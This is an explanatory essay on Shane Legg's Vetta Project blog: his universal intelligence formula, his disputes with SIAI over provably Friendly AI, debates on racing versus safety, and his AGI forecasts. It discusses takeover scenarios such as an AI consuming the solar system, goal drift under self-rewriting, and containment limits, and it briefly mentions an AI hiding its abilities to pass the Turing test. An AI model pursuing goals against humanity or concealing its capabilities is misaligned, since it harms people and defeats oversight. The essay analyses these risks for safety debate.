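# Shane Legg's Vetta Project blog: forecasts of human-level AI and doubts about Friendly AI

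## Who Shane Legg was and what Friendly AI meant in the 2000s

Shane Legg is a computer scientist from New Zealand who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. He is now chief AGI scientist at its successor, Google DeepMind. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the range of cognitive tasks people can do. Before DeepMind started, and for a short while afterward, Legg kept a personal blog called the Vetta Project. There he forecast human-level AI for the 2020s, argued that nobody could prove an AI safe in advance, and warned that advanced AI might endanger humanity.

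In many of those posts, Legg was arguing with the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a small American non-profit. Its principal researcher, Eliezer Yudkowsky, wanted what he called Friendly AI, an advanced AI whose goals stay good for humanity even as it improves itself. Legg agreed with SIAI that advanced AI posed a real danger but disagreed about what anyone could do about it. Much of that disagreement stemmed from the kind of theory he worked on for his doctorate.

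Legg trained in mathematics, wrote a master's thesis in Auckland on Solomonoff induction, an idealised theory of prediction, and then wrote software. According to a speaker biography that estropico (2009) posted on an events site, he worked "mostly for American companies specialising in artificial intelligence". One of them was Webmind, a startup founded by the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel. Legg told Despres, in *Interview with Shane Legg*, that two and a half years as a database programmer had taught him that regular office work was "totally and absolutely not for me".

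In 2003 he returned to university as a doctoral student of Marcus Hutter at IDSIA, an AI institute near Lugano in Switzerland. He finished in June 2008 with a thesis called *Machine Super Intelligence*, and by 2009 he was a postdoctoral researcher at the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit at University College London, where he met Hassabis. This move from pure theory to neuroscience built on an interest he had shown in the thesis. In its last chapter, he compares several routes to intelligent machines, acknowledges that nobody can predict a theoretical breakthrough, and discusses at length what researchers might copy from the neocortex.

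### AIXI and a number for intelligence

Hutter's main idea was AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent. The agent interacts with an unknown world in turns, each time taking an action and then receiving an observation and a numerical reward. AIXI considers every computer program that could have produced the history so far, giving shorter programs more weight. For each possible plan, it calculates the reward under each program, takes the weighted average, and picks the action with the best expected long-run reward. After the next observation, it rules out the programs that were wrong and repeats the calculation.

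The prediction half of AIXI comes from Ray Solomonoff's work in the 1960s. His predictor is passive, like an astronomer forecasting the planets, because its predictions don't change what happens next. In the late 1990s Hutter added actions, so the agent can affect what happens next, as a chess player does. He then proved that AIXI converges to optimal behaviour in any setting where a general agent can. Legg writes in his thesis abstract, "Surely then artificial intelligence has been solved? Not quite." AIXI needs infinite computing power, so no real computer can run it.

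It can still serve as a yardstick, though. If AIXI is the best possible agent, then whatever quantity AIXI maximises ought to work for grading all the others. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, started by collecting definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers, and boiled them down to an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Then they turned that into a formula:

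$$\Upsilon(\pi) := \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, meaning any rule at all for choosing the next action given the history so far.
- $\mu$ is one environment, and $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never goes above 1.
- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect to collect in environment $\mu$.
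- $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight the environment gets. Every extra bit halves it, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one that takes 20 bits gets about one in a million.
- $\Upsilon$ (upsilon) is the final score, which they call universal intelligence.

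The formula gives simpler environments more weight. There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally, and Legg and Hutter favor the simple ones because of Occam's razor, the rule that you should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. They illustrate it with the kind of question you get in an IQ test: what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8? Nearly everyone says 10. But the polynomial $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also fits those four numbers, and its next value is 58. The test marks 58 as wrong, so it implicitly tests for Occam's razor, which the formula does explicitly.

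The resulting ranking looks sensible at the low end. An agent that acts at random scores badly. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that played chess at world-champion level, also scores very low, because it earns high reward in a single, fairly complicated environment and almost none anywhere else. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions earned reward scores higher than both. A longer memory or the ability to plan two steps ahead raises its score further.

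One problem with this measure is that nobody can compute $K$, so nobody can compute an agent's exact score. Another is that the weights depend on which programming language (formally, which universal Turing machine) you use to measure program length. Legg and Hutter concede that switching languages can change which of two agents scores higher. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines and simple reference machines, but had no elegant fix. In 2011, when Legg was at DeepMind, he and Veness looked for a workable approximation in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) makes a more basic objection. It welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to decision-making across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. If you don't accept that simple environments deserve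 more weight, the formula no longer justifies this particular scale.

Even so, it's easy to see how working with this definition every day would shape someone's view of superhuman intelligence. An IQ score compares you with other people, so an IQ of 10,000 doesn't mean much. Universal intelligence is defined without reference to humans. The scale runs from random behaviour at the bottom to AIXI, which has the highest score any agent can get, with people somewhere in between. Legg and Hutter weren't sure people would score very well, since so much of the brain is specialised for handling input from human senses. Under this definition, "far above human level" is just a range on the scale, and the only open question is whether anyone can build a machine that reaches it.

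Legg addresses that question in his thesis by comparing the physics of brains and computers. A human brain weighs about 1.4 kg and runs on 25 watts, while a big supercomputer of 2008 could draw 10 megawatts. By his figures, the wires on a microchip are 20 times thinner than axons (the brain's wiring). They also carry signals 4 million times faster and run at 20 million times the frequency. The speed figure is too high, since he assumes that chip signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, and real ones are slower. But even if it were several orders of magnitude lower, it would still support his point that the brain evolved under limits on size, power and materials that engineers don't share. He added that this only shows such machines are possible in principle, and that designing one might be beyond us.

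The formula also takes no account of what the reward in $V$ is for, so an agent could score extremely well while pursuing goals that would be terrible for everybody else. Legg's thesis makes a similar point near the end, where he writes that "power amplifies intention". But a few pages earlier he suggests that universal intelligence could be the basis of a fitness function for artificial evolution, with higher-scoring programs reproducing. Yudkowsky had been arguing against this sort of plan for years. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* he recalls persuading one would-be AGI builder that you couldn't just find the right fitness metric for an evolutionary algorithm and had to take Friendly AI into account.

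### Friendly AI and the demand for proof

In June 2001, SIAI, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published the founding document of Friendly AI, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001). It defines the subject as getting "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" out of AI systems that have advanced far enough to make real-world plans. The term "Friendly" refers to the system's outward behavior and leaves the internal design open. It does not refer to giving machines a friendly personality or copying human friendship instincts.

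The problem is hard because the definition also covers every AI beyond that point. Yudkowsky expected that an AI able to rewrite its own code and add hardware would quickly go from human level to far beyond it. This rules out many obvious safety measures, such as relying on the AI to miss a loophole or believe something false, because they stop working once it gets smarter. He also thought designers should assume that they couldn't hold the AI back by force. Whatever keeps it friendly has to be part of its goals and remain there after the AI redesigns itself.

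In one of his examples, someone asks an AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis, and it converts the solar system into computer hardware to do so, killing everyone. A sceptic might cite this to show that no definition of friendliness is safe. Yudkowsky answers that everyone who hears the story immediately knows that the AI has done something unfriendly, so people already have this knowledge and the task is to build an AI that fully understands it too.

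The case for wanting proof rather than extensive, careful testing is mostly that small error rates compound. Suppose that each time an AI rewrites itself, there is a one in a thousand chance that the new version's goals are slightly wrong, and that nothing later corrects them. After a thousand rewrites, the chance that the original goals are intact is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. After five thousand, it is below 1%. An error rate that would be excellent in ordinary software is far too high here, and testing can't solve the problem because the versions that most need testing don't exist yet. A proof that each rewrite preserves the goals would eliminate the kinds of error it covers.

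Yudkowsky compared AI to computer chips. A processor has too many possible states to test them all, and nobody can patch the silicon once it has shipped. So engineers prove that parts of the design meet the specification, and a machine checks each step of the proof. By this reasoning, if people can do that for a circuit with millions of transistors, size alone doesn't make such a proof impossible for an AI.

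I'd push on two parts of this.

The calculation assumes that errors only accumulate, but Yudkowsky wanted an AI that would do the friendly thing even if one of its programmers had got "friendly" wrong, which means an AI that can repair some of its own mistakes. The result depends heavily on how much it can repair. The chip comparison also has a gap, because Friendly AI had no specification like the one a chip designer starts with. "Ask twenty different futurists, get twenty different answers," according to the 2001 document. Its quick summary of friendliness, "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity", was meant for human readers, and a theorem-checker could not use it.

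People close to SIAI also had trouble finding the full argument written down. Ben Goertzel had written a glowing endorsement for the front of *Creating Friendly AI* and later became an adviser to the institute. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010), he says he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the topic without finding a clear logical case, so he had to put one together himself. He argues roughly that, on SIAI's view, if someone builds an advanced AGI without a "provably Friendly architecture", its intelligence will probably increase very fast, and then things will probably go very badly. This is a critic's reconstruction, so it needs some caution, but it shows what a well-informed reader took SIAI's position to be.

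Outsiders had picked up a more ambitious version of the goal. In *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*, a write-up of a talk Legg gave in London, Wood (2009) describes it as a framework that would keep AIs very safe no matter how intelligent they became, and that all AI research would eventually have to adopt.

### The blog and what is left of it

Legg knew this circle well, and after his doctorate he won the $10,000 Canadian Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence Prize. In his thesis, he called the Singularity Institute (SIAI) "perhaps the premier organisation" working on safe and beneficial AI and mentioned that it had one of Hutter's papers on its core reading list. Nick Hay, a doctoral student associated with the institute, was investigating whether AIXI theory could help study the safety of intelligent machines, and Legg hoped his own gentle introduction to AIXI would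 bring in more people. He also noted, a little drily, that none of Yudkowsky's writings had yet appeared in mainstream peer-reviewed journals.

Legg told Despres that he would like to make a significant contribution to AI safety, but said it was "a very tricky problem so unfortunately I'm not expecting much".

Legg kept the blog on the same personal site as his papers. He was already criticising the idea of provable friendliness there in 2006, and he was still posting forecasts at the end of 2011, more than a year into his work at DeepMind. Other bloggers quoted his posts and argued with them. In *another prediction for human level ai*, Al Fin (2009) reproduced what he considered the best part of a December 2009 post, then objected that human intelligence is not algorithmic, so faster computers wouldn't automatically lead to human-level AI. Legg's thesis had already dismissed claims that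 the brain has some special ingredient, calling them a form of vitalism, the old belief that living things run on something beyond ordinary physics.

Much of the blog now survives through this kind of copying. A LessWrong post titled *2009 shane legg funding safe agi* contains a long passage from August 2009 in which Legg says SIAI wanted a single, centrally coordinated effort towards a "provably correct system". The Internet Archive also has files from the site, including a July 2011 capture of Legg and Hutter's paper. The writer Gwern Branwen's website has a copy of Wood's account of the London talk, including the readers' comments.

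## The case against provably Friendly AI, 2006 to 2009

Legg published two posts attacking Friendly AI in September 2006, "Friendly AI is bunk" on the 9th and "Unprovability of Friendly AI" on the 15th. He raised two objections that need different answers. The first is that nobody can define "Friendly" mathematically, so there is nothing to prove yet. The second is that even with a perfect definition, it may not be possible to prove that a powerful enough machine meets it. The first objection has held up well, but Legg's attempt to prove that no such proof is possible has not.

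### Defining "Friendly"

In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) cite both posts when they warn that formalising the goal of Friendliness is "a subtler matter than it might seem". Moral philosophers have long struggled to formalise human morality.

Yudkowsky's candidate, proposed in 2004, was Coherent Extrapolated Volition (CEV), which roughly means that the AI should act on the values all people would share if they were at their best. Goertzel and Pitt illustrate a difficulty with the example of Bob Jones, who often feels a strong desire to kill all Martians but deeply wants to be a nonviolent person. CEV follows the aspiration, so killing Martians doesn't count as one of Bob's values. But somebody still has to write a rule that separates passing urges from deep aspirations and works for everybody.

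Goertzel himself proposed looking for a compact, consistent set of values close to what humanity collectively holds. That set would exclude killing Martians because hardly anyone wants to do it. The two rules therefore give the same result in Bob's case, but for unrelated reasons. They could easily give different results if most people had Bob's urge and also regretted it as he does.

It would also be hard to check that a finished definition was the right one. In *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 1*, Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, puts the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90% if SIAI ever activated its AGI, though he admits he has no tight argument for this. He quotes a better argument from Wei Dai, who worried that someone would show a design to be safe and then find that the proof, or the formal notion of "safety" inside it, was wrong. Dai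 pointed out that this happens a lot in cryptography. A cryptographer can prove that no attacker with certain abilities will break a cipher, and then an attacker breaks it using an ability the proof didn't cover.

### The proof that failed

In *Open Source AI* (2008), Bill Hibbard describes the argument of "Unprovability of Friendly AI" and the debate with Yudkowsky that followed on Legg's blog. Legg produced a proof that nobody can prove what an AI will be able to achieve in the physical world. Yudkowsky replied that he only wanted to prove that the AI would keep its friendly intentions as it evolved, not what it could achieve.

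He later spelled this out in a comment reproduced in *The GOLEM Eats the Chinese Parent* (Goertzel, 2010). The proof would cover only events inside the processor, where everything is highly deterministic. It would show that the AI tries to maximise a particular goal function given its beliefs, and that it preserves this entire property whenever it modifies itself, but not that the AI succeeds.

So Legg's proof, as Hibbard reports it, did not address the theorem Yudkowsky wanted. Legg's proof was about the results of an AI's actions, and Yudkowsky wanted a theorem about what the AI is trying to do. You can be confident about the second without being confident about the first, just as you can be confident that a surgeon is trying to save a patient without being confident that the patient will live.

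Hibbard didn't accept this answer. He argued that an AI's intentions run on physical hardware, so keeping them constrained is something the AI has to achieve in the physical world. If you can't prove anything about what it achieves there, you can't prove that its intentions will last. This is strictly true, but by the same standard nobody has ever verified a computer chip, since a stray particle can flip a bit in any chip. Engineers assume that the hardware works and prove the rest. Hibbard's point is stronger against an AI that designs its own hardware, because the assumption then has to cover machines that don't exist yet.

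The sketch did not hold up as a proof, and even people sympathetic to its conclusion came to accept this. It is unclear whether Legg formally withdrew it. By 2008, though, he was arguing that Friendliness would take too long to solve, which suggests he no longer believed he had proved it unsolvable.

Goertzel calls the AI described in Yudkowsky's reply "internally" Friendly, as opposed to "physically" Friendly, and only the physical kind does anyone any good. He gives a deliberately silly example in which aliens annihilate any planet that produces a being with an IQ over 1000. An AI that intelligent would get everyone killed, even if its intentions were flawless. A proof about the physical world could exclude aliens by assumption, but it would still rest on current physics. Goertzel notes that people in the 1800s could have "proved" nuclear weapons impossible in the same way.

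Goertzel thought the internal half might not be so hard, provided the designers kept some parts of the system fixed. In his GOLEM design, one program searches for better versions of the AI, another predicts what each version would lead to, and a separate Goal Evaluator scores those futures against the original goal. The system then adopts the version with the best expected score. The goal includes keeping this arrangement in place. Goertzel conjectured that one could prove such a system would never drift, as long as the Goal Evaluator worked and nobody tampered with the hardware. He had sketched some theorems, but called them "pretty weak" and hadn't typed them up.

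Even a strong version would have left Legg with what he considered the really hard problem, building a Goal Evaluator that updates its goals as the world changes while keeping their spirit. This is the same problem as defining "Friendly."

### A theorem about prediction that did hold

Legg had much firmer results about a narrower question. In *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), he studied programs that read a sequence of 0s and 1s and guess the next digit. A predictor "learns" a sequence if, after some point, it always guesses correctly. Solomonoff's ideal predictor can learn any sequence that a computer could generate, but no computer can run it. Legg asked whether a short, elegant program that runs on a real computer could learn nearly all of these sequences.

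No, because for any predictor $p$ we can construct a sequence $\omega$ (omega) whose every digit $p$ predicts wrongly. The first digit is the opposite of $p$'s first prediction, and each later digit is the opposite of what $p$ predicts from the digits before it.

Suppose $p$ guesses 0 at the start and afterwards guesses that the last digit will repeat. The sequence that defeats it begins with 1. $p$ then guesses 1 and gets 0, then guesses 0 and gets 1, which produces 101010... A child could predict this sequence, and so could a slightly smarter predictor, but a different sequence defeats that predictor.

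The sequence is also barely more complex than the predictor. To generate it, you need the code for $p$ plus a few lines that flip each guess. In terms of Kolmogorov complexity $K$,

$$K(\omega) \le K(p) + c$$

where $c$ is the length of those extra lines and doesn't depend on which predictor you picked.

Now suppose $p$ can learn every computable sequence with complexity up to $n$. If $p$ were much simpler than $n$, the sequence built to defeat it would also have complexity below $n$. Then $p$ would have to learn a sequence that it always gets wrong, which is a contradiction. So

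$$K(p) \ge n - c$$

A predictor that learns every sequence up to a million bits of complexity must itself be roughly that complex. Extra computing time doesn't help, because the bound is on the program's length. Legg also proved that such predictors exist.

His incompleteness result builds on this. The argument uses a set of axioms that never proves anything false and a program that searches through every possible proof from those axioms. When the program finds a proof that some particular predictor learns all sequences up to complexity $n$, it prints that predictor and stops.

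This search program contains the axioms, the search routine and the number $n$. The axioms and the routine stay the same size whatever $n$ is, and writing down a number like one million takes only about 20 bits. So for large $n$, if the search succeeded, a short program would print a predictor with a complexity of roughly $n$, which is impossible by the definition of complexity. The search must therefore never find anything. Above some threshold, powerful predictors exist, but nobody working from those axioms can prove that any particular one is that powerful. Adding more axioms raises the threshold without removing it.

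Legg concluded that this limits the power of mathematics to analyse prediction algorithms "and indeed intelligent systems in general". He made the same argument in his thesis two years later.

### From predictors to Friendly AI

The inference from this theorem to "nobody can prove a powerful AI Friendly" is open to a few objections, some stronger than others.

A common reply is that a problem with no general solution can still be solved in particular cases. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) gave this reply to a later article, which argued that nobody could contain a superintelligence. The article relied on Rice's theorem, a result in computability theory under which no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program has a given behavioural property. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* points out that engineers don't work with arbitrary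 programs. People proved Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement. A team could choose a design that makes a proof possible, and develop the design and proof together.

Writing the program and the proof side by side works against Rice's theorem but doesn't quite deal with Legg's. Above his threshold, no proof exists for any individual predictor, however carefully it is built.

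It does help to notice that the unprovable statement concerns a very demanding kind of predictive power. The predictor has to learn every sequence up to a given complexity, including those that take extremely long to compute. Legg traced the whole difficulty to those sequences, and nobody needs an AI that can predict them.

More importantly, a safety proof doesn't have to show that a system is powerful, only that if it is powerful, then it is safe. For example, ten lines of code could wrap an enormously complicated predictor and discard any output except a single 0 or 1. Nobody may ever be able to prove how good the predictor is, but it is easy to prove that the whole program only outputs single digits. Yudkowsky's proposed theorem is also conditional, since it covers what the AI tries to do given its beliefs, whether or not those beliefs are any good.

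The wrapper example is also far from Friendliness, because an AI that can only print one digit might still print the digit that persuades somebody to do something terrible. Legg's theorem still gives reason to worry because, as Goertzel notes, an AI might contain more information than any axiom system people can comprehend, and they then couldn't understand proofs about many of its interesting properties. The theorem makes some proofs impossible and suggests that people may be unable to understand others, but it doesn't show that the proof SIAI wanted is among them.

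The definition problem has held up better as an objection than the incompleteness problem. CSER could already cite the successful verification of an operating system, and by 2026 AI systems were writing machine-checked proofs themselves, which removes much of the labour that made this kind of work rare. But a proof needs an exact statement of what is to be proved. Programmers can write one for a property such as "never reads another program's memory", while Friendliness still has no such specification. The leading AI models of 2026 are also huge trained networks that no one designed with a proof in mind, and their developers rely on testing and monitoring instead.

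### The argument over who gets there first

By 2008 Legg had shifted to a practical objection. On 30 September Yudkowsky published *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, an essay about realising in late 2002 that his earlier AI proposals would have been lethal if they had worked. He concluded that he should not proceed until he positively knew it was safe. Legg commented on the essay that this approach was risky.

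As Legg understood it, the plan was to find an extremely robust solution to Friendliness and only then build a powerful AGI. He thought anyone working without a concrete AGI design would miss important things. He also expected solving Friendliness to take longer than building a powerful AGI, so a group that insisted on this order would probably not be the first to build one.

Yudkowsky answered that Friendliness was a style of AGI research, in which you rule out large sections of the possible designs as unstable, rather than a part you attach to an AGI. He compared the problem to a "sheer blank wall" that is just as high however little time you have, so close rivals are bad news but don't make the problem any easier. He thought that in practice you couldn't see the problem properly until you had stopped thinking about your rivals.

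Legg saw SIAI as one small group among many, attempting a harder version of the problem with fewer of the available methods. If someone was going to switch on a superintelligent machine, he preferred one that would "only probably kill us" to one whose builders had never considered safety. Most of the AI researchers he talked to thought AGI safety was nuts. He summed up his position as "maximise the safety of the first powerful AGI", because that was likely to be the one that mattered.

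Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, replied that speed is useless unless you know your plan leads to a good outcome, and that you can't reach a Friendly AI faster by leaving out the Friendly part. He also rejected the idea of making a design safer at the last minute. If you know 100 bits of a 150-bit key, finding ten more makes a lucky guess about a thousand times more likely, but a trillion possibilities remain, so you still won't open the lock.

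Whether Legg or Nesov is right depends on how much a partial effort at safety helps. In an invented example, a careful project has a 5% chance of finishing first and a 90% chance of being safe if it does, while anyone else's AGI has a 1% chance of being safe. Humanity's overall chance of a safe outcome is then about 5.5%. Hurrying raises the project's chance of finishing first to 30%. If the hurried design has a 30% chance of being safe, humanity's chance rises to 9.7%, and Legg is right. If the hurried design is no safer than anyone else's, humanity's chance falls to 1%, and Nesov is right. Hurrying improves humanity's chance only if the hurried design has more than about a 16% chance of being safe.

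Nobody in the thread had evidence for a number like that. In his key analogy, Nesov assumed that nearly all designs fail completely, which was the point in dispute. Tim Tyler objected in a later comment that outcomes probably come in a range, and that treating them as pass-or-fail could cause serious problems if they aren't. Legg didn't explain how a developer would know that its machine would only *probably* kill everyone.

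The two sides disagreed less than they seemed to. Nesov conceded that a plan with a known 1% chance of success already counts as a Friendly AI design, if not a very good one, and that people should use it if they otherwise faced near-certain doom. He used "provability" mostly to mean knowing what you are doing. Yudkowsky liked this so much that he joked about someone channelling him. Nesov's standard is much weaker than the mathematical guarantee Legg had attacked in 2006, and Legg could have accepted most of it. The remaining question was whether anyone could get that knowledge before somebody else built an AGI.

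Carl Shulman, also commenting, saw nothing wrong in principle with taking fewer precautions to beat a more reckless rival, but he thought the reasoning goes wrong when people apply it in a biased way. That worry seems right, because every team has an incentive to think its competitors are the reckless ones.

Yudkowsky's reason for hope was that reckless people wouldn't be good enough to succeed. He believed there was an upper bound on how smart someone could be and still charge ahead, and that anyone who got past it would stop and work on Friendliness instead. He called this the last thread on which humanity's doom hung. A commenter called William Quixote later gave two reasons to doubt it. Intelligent people can be willing to take more risks with other people's lives, and an institution can push a decent person into acting on its values instead of their own. Both reasons seem much more plausible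 than Yudkowsky's upper bound.

### Funding several teams

In August 2009 Legg proposed an alternative in a post called "Funding safe AGI". He thought that SIAI was betting everything on a single, highly constrained approach, and that this meant "almost certain failure". He wanted a parent organisation that would work like a venture capital firm for AGI. It would back several promising teams, drop those that failed to make progress, and replace them with new teams and new ideas. It would also develop general ideas about safety in the background. Once a team started to make serious progress, the focus would move to making that team's design as safe as possible.

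This makes sense as a way to win a race. If each team has an independent 5% chance of winning, five teams together have about a 23% chance. It also addresses Legg's complaint about working on Friendliness without a concrete design, because the safety researchers would eventually have a real one to work with.

But the plan assumes that safety can be added later. Nesov had already argued that you can't add a "Friendliness module" to a nearly finished AGI, and Yudkowsky wanted to rule out unstable designs before anyone built them. Legg's parent organisation would choose teams by their progress. If the designs that progress fastest are also the hardest to make safe, it would keep choosing the wrong teams and then ask its safety researchers to fix the result.

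Competition is a problem here too. A team that loses its funding can take what it has learned to an investor who has no interest in safety. The parent organisation would also have to hold back its own leading team for safety work just when outside rivals were most likely to catch up. Legg's plan makes it more likely that a safety-minded group finishes first, but it leaves open how much of its lead the group could give up for safety work without being overtaken.

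Above all, the plan needs time between "serious progress" and danger. Goertzel and Pitt also relied on having time when they recommended starting soon and developing AGI and its ethics together, while slow hardware would still keep the pace manageable. Hibbard thought there might be years or even decades between human-level AI and an intelligence explosion, because a new mind has to learn from experience. Yudkowsky expected the transition to be quick. If it took a few weeks, Legg's safety team would have only that long to do work that he had expected to take longer than building the AGI.

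## Forecasts of human-level AI and of its dangers, 2009 to 2011

Legg reviewed his predictions on the blog at the end of each year. In December 2009, in a post called "Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING", he first gave a probability distribution for when "roughly human level AGI" would arrive. The most likely year (the mode) was 2025, the mean was 2028, and he was 90% confident that the date would fall between 2018 and 2036.

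### Computing power

The post starts with a graph of the fastest supercomputers of the previous fifty years, scored on LINPACK, a benchmark that measures how fast a machine solves a large system of linear equations. The scores had grown exponentially. People had told Legg in 1990, and again in 2000, that the growth couldn't last another decade, and both times it did. He predicted that speeds would keep rising, to about $10^{18}$ operations a second (an exaflop) by 2020 and, even if growth slowed a bit, to $10^{20}$ before 2030, a figure he called "just plain nuts".

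Legg was talking about the fastest machine in the world, but Al Fin reported him as predicting that exaflop computers would be commonplace by 2020. Legg's figure for desktops was far lower, about $10^{13}$ operations a second for a PC with two high-end graphics cards.

The first forecast came true about two years late. The TOP500 list ranks supercomputers by LINPACK score twice a year. Japan's Fugaku led it at the end of 2020 with 0.44 exaflops, and in mid-2022 the American machine Frontier became the first on the list to pass one exaflop. This is a good result for a forecast that required more than 500-fold growth in eleven years.

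The second forecast looks unlikely to come true. China's LineShine leads the November 2026 list with 2.198 exaflops, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026), so the top score has only doubled since mid-2022. It would have to grow another 45-fold in about three years to reach $10^{20}$ before 2030. At the recent pace, that would take until the late 2040s. All 500 machines together total 19.57 exaflops, about a fifth of the target, according to the Chinese news report *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (翁, 2026).

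However, most of the new hardware now goes into AI clusters that never appear on the list. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the AI computing power installed worldwide equals more than 15 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. One H100 can do roughly $10^{15}$ operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training neural networks, so on paper 100,000 of them reach $10^{20}$. LINPACK scores require 64-bit arithmetic, which is more precise but slower, so these clusters don't make Legg's forecast correct. But AI developers did get the computing power he had in mind, and they got it early.

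The commenter Aron doubted that hardware was heading the right way, given how little power a brain uses. Legg replied that a processor's energy use rises with the square of its clock frequency. A core running at a tenth of the speed therefore uses a hundredth of the energy, so a hundred slow cores use as much energy as one fast core and do ten times the work, if the job can be divided among them. He thought graphics chips were already moving in this direction and becoming more like a brain.

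Legg concluded that computing power was probably no longer the obstacle and that the main question was whether anyone could find the right algorithms. He added that faster machines help with the search and let the algorithms be less efficient. This qualification proved more important than the conclusion, because the algorithms that worked best kept improving as developers gave them more computing power.

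### A design borrowed from the brain

For the algorithms, Legg relied on what he had learned at the Gatsby Unit about reinforcement learning, or learning from rewards. One form of it, temporal difference learning, corrects each prediction using the next one. A chess player who realises on move 20 that she is losing can lower her estimate of the position on move 19 without waiting for the game to end. Legg wrote that the brain does essentially this, although the evidence pointed to three versions of the algorithm. The brain also seems to switch between planning with a model of the world and acting without one. When he asked leading experts whether they would understand the system within ten years, they said they already had a good idea how it worked.

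Legg explained in the comments that this mattered because many people had told him reinforcement learning had nothing to do with AGI. He argued that if the brain uses it, at least one working intelligence does, which makes it a reasonable part of a design. Each such hint narrows the range of designs a builder has to search.

This is decent evidence that reinforcement learning is useful, but much weaker evidence about when human-level AI will arrive. Legg called the cortex, the brain's outer layer, the "really tough nut to crack", and said it was hard to tell how much real progress anyone was making on it. He didn't expect neuroscientists studying it to help AGI builders much for at least five years.

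He hoped machine learning would provide a substitute. His candidates included deep belief networks, in which each layer learns patterns in the output of the layer below. He guessed that within ten years these and a few related methods would produce models powerful enough to "essentially fill the role of cortex within an AGI".

By the end of 2019, Legg had proved right about the general route but wrong about the methods. Multi-layered networks that learn from data had taken over computer vision, speech recognition and language processing. But researchers had largely stopped using deep belief networks, and the leading language models used the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. The role of cortex is too vaguely defined to score whether any of this filled it.

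### Where 2025 came from

Legg had already been predicting 2025 for ten years, so the date did not come from the neuroscience. In 2023 he told the podcaster Patel, in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, that he had formed the belief around 2001, after reading Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. On the blog he had dated the belief to 1999.

Legg took from Kurzweil the idea that computing power and the world's stock of data would both grow exponentially for at least a few decades. That would make scalable algorithms, which can use more of both, increasingly valuable, so people would probably find some. Better algorithms would in turn make more computing power and data worth paying for. He extended the trends and worked out that it should become possible in the 2020s to train a model on far more data than a person experiences in a lifetime, which he thought would eventually unlock AGI.

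This is a better argument than the one in the 2009 post, and it fits what happened well, but the 2009 post doesn't mention the quantity of training data. Legg may well have reasoned this way around 2001, though the evidence is his own memory more than twenty years later. It's also a little suspicious that his most likely date didn't change after a year of neuroscience. The mean of 2028 was new, but Legg said this was because he had written his beliefs down more carefully and noticed how much probability he gave to the 2030s, not because he had become more pessimistic.

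Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, examined 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. The most common answer was 15 to 25 years away, whatever year the prediction was made, and they couldn't tell experts' predictions from anyone else's. Legg's 2009 figures, 16 and 19 years away, are in that range. But he didn't keep pushing the date back. His predicted date was 26 years away in 1999 and 13 years away at the end of 2011, so his forecast could be proved wrong.

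### The objection to 90% confidence

Carl Shulman raised the best objection in the comments. He argued that people with similar ability and knowledge of AI and neuroscience didn't seem to agree with Legg, so to be 90% sure of an 18-year window, Legg needed a good explanation of why they were wrong.

Legg answered that he knew very few people who followed theoretical neuroscience, cared about AGI design and took the growth in computing power seriously. The ones he had asked gave similar dates. He admitted this was "quite likely a selection bias", both in whom he asked and in who bothers to study all three areas.

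Shulman then named Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT with expertise in both fields, who disagreed very strongly, especially with the 90% figure. Legg replied, "Let's hope that he's right." He thought cognitive science was unlikely to help much with AGI, then conceded that he hadn't had much exposure to cognitive science.

Shulman had the better argument. Legg's reply gives a reason to expect AGI sooner than other experts did, but it doesn't justify such a narrow window. Legg left 10% for all other possibilities combined, including every date after 2036, even though he had just said that he couldn't tell how fast work on the cortex was going.

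Even AGI enthusiasts were less sure than Legg. Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010), in *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, questioned 21 people at AGI-09, a conference of AGI researchers in Washington in March 2009. AI Impacts, a project that studies AI timelines, reports in *AGI-09 Survey* that their median date for a 50% chance of an AI passing the Turing test was 2040. Legg's 90% window ended in 2036, four years earlier. AI Impacts also warns that people who attend such a conference are probably unusually optimistic.

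The comparison is inexact. To pass the Turing test, a machine must be mistaken for a human in conversation, and the attendees disagreed about how hard that was. One thought Nobel-quality science would be easier for a machine, because it would have to hide its superior abilities to seem human.

### The log-normal curve

At the end of 2010 Legg described his forecast as a log-normal distribution, a skewed curve with a long tail of later dates. On 31 December 2011 he said he was leaving it unchanged, with a mean of 2028 and a mode of 2025. He gave these dates on the assumption that "nothing crazy happens like a nuclear war".

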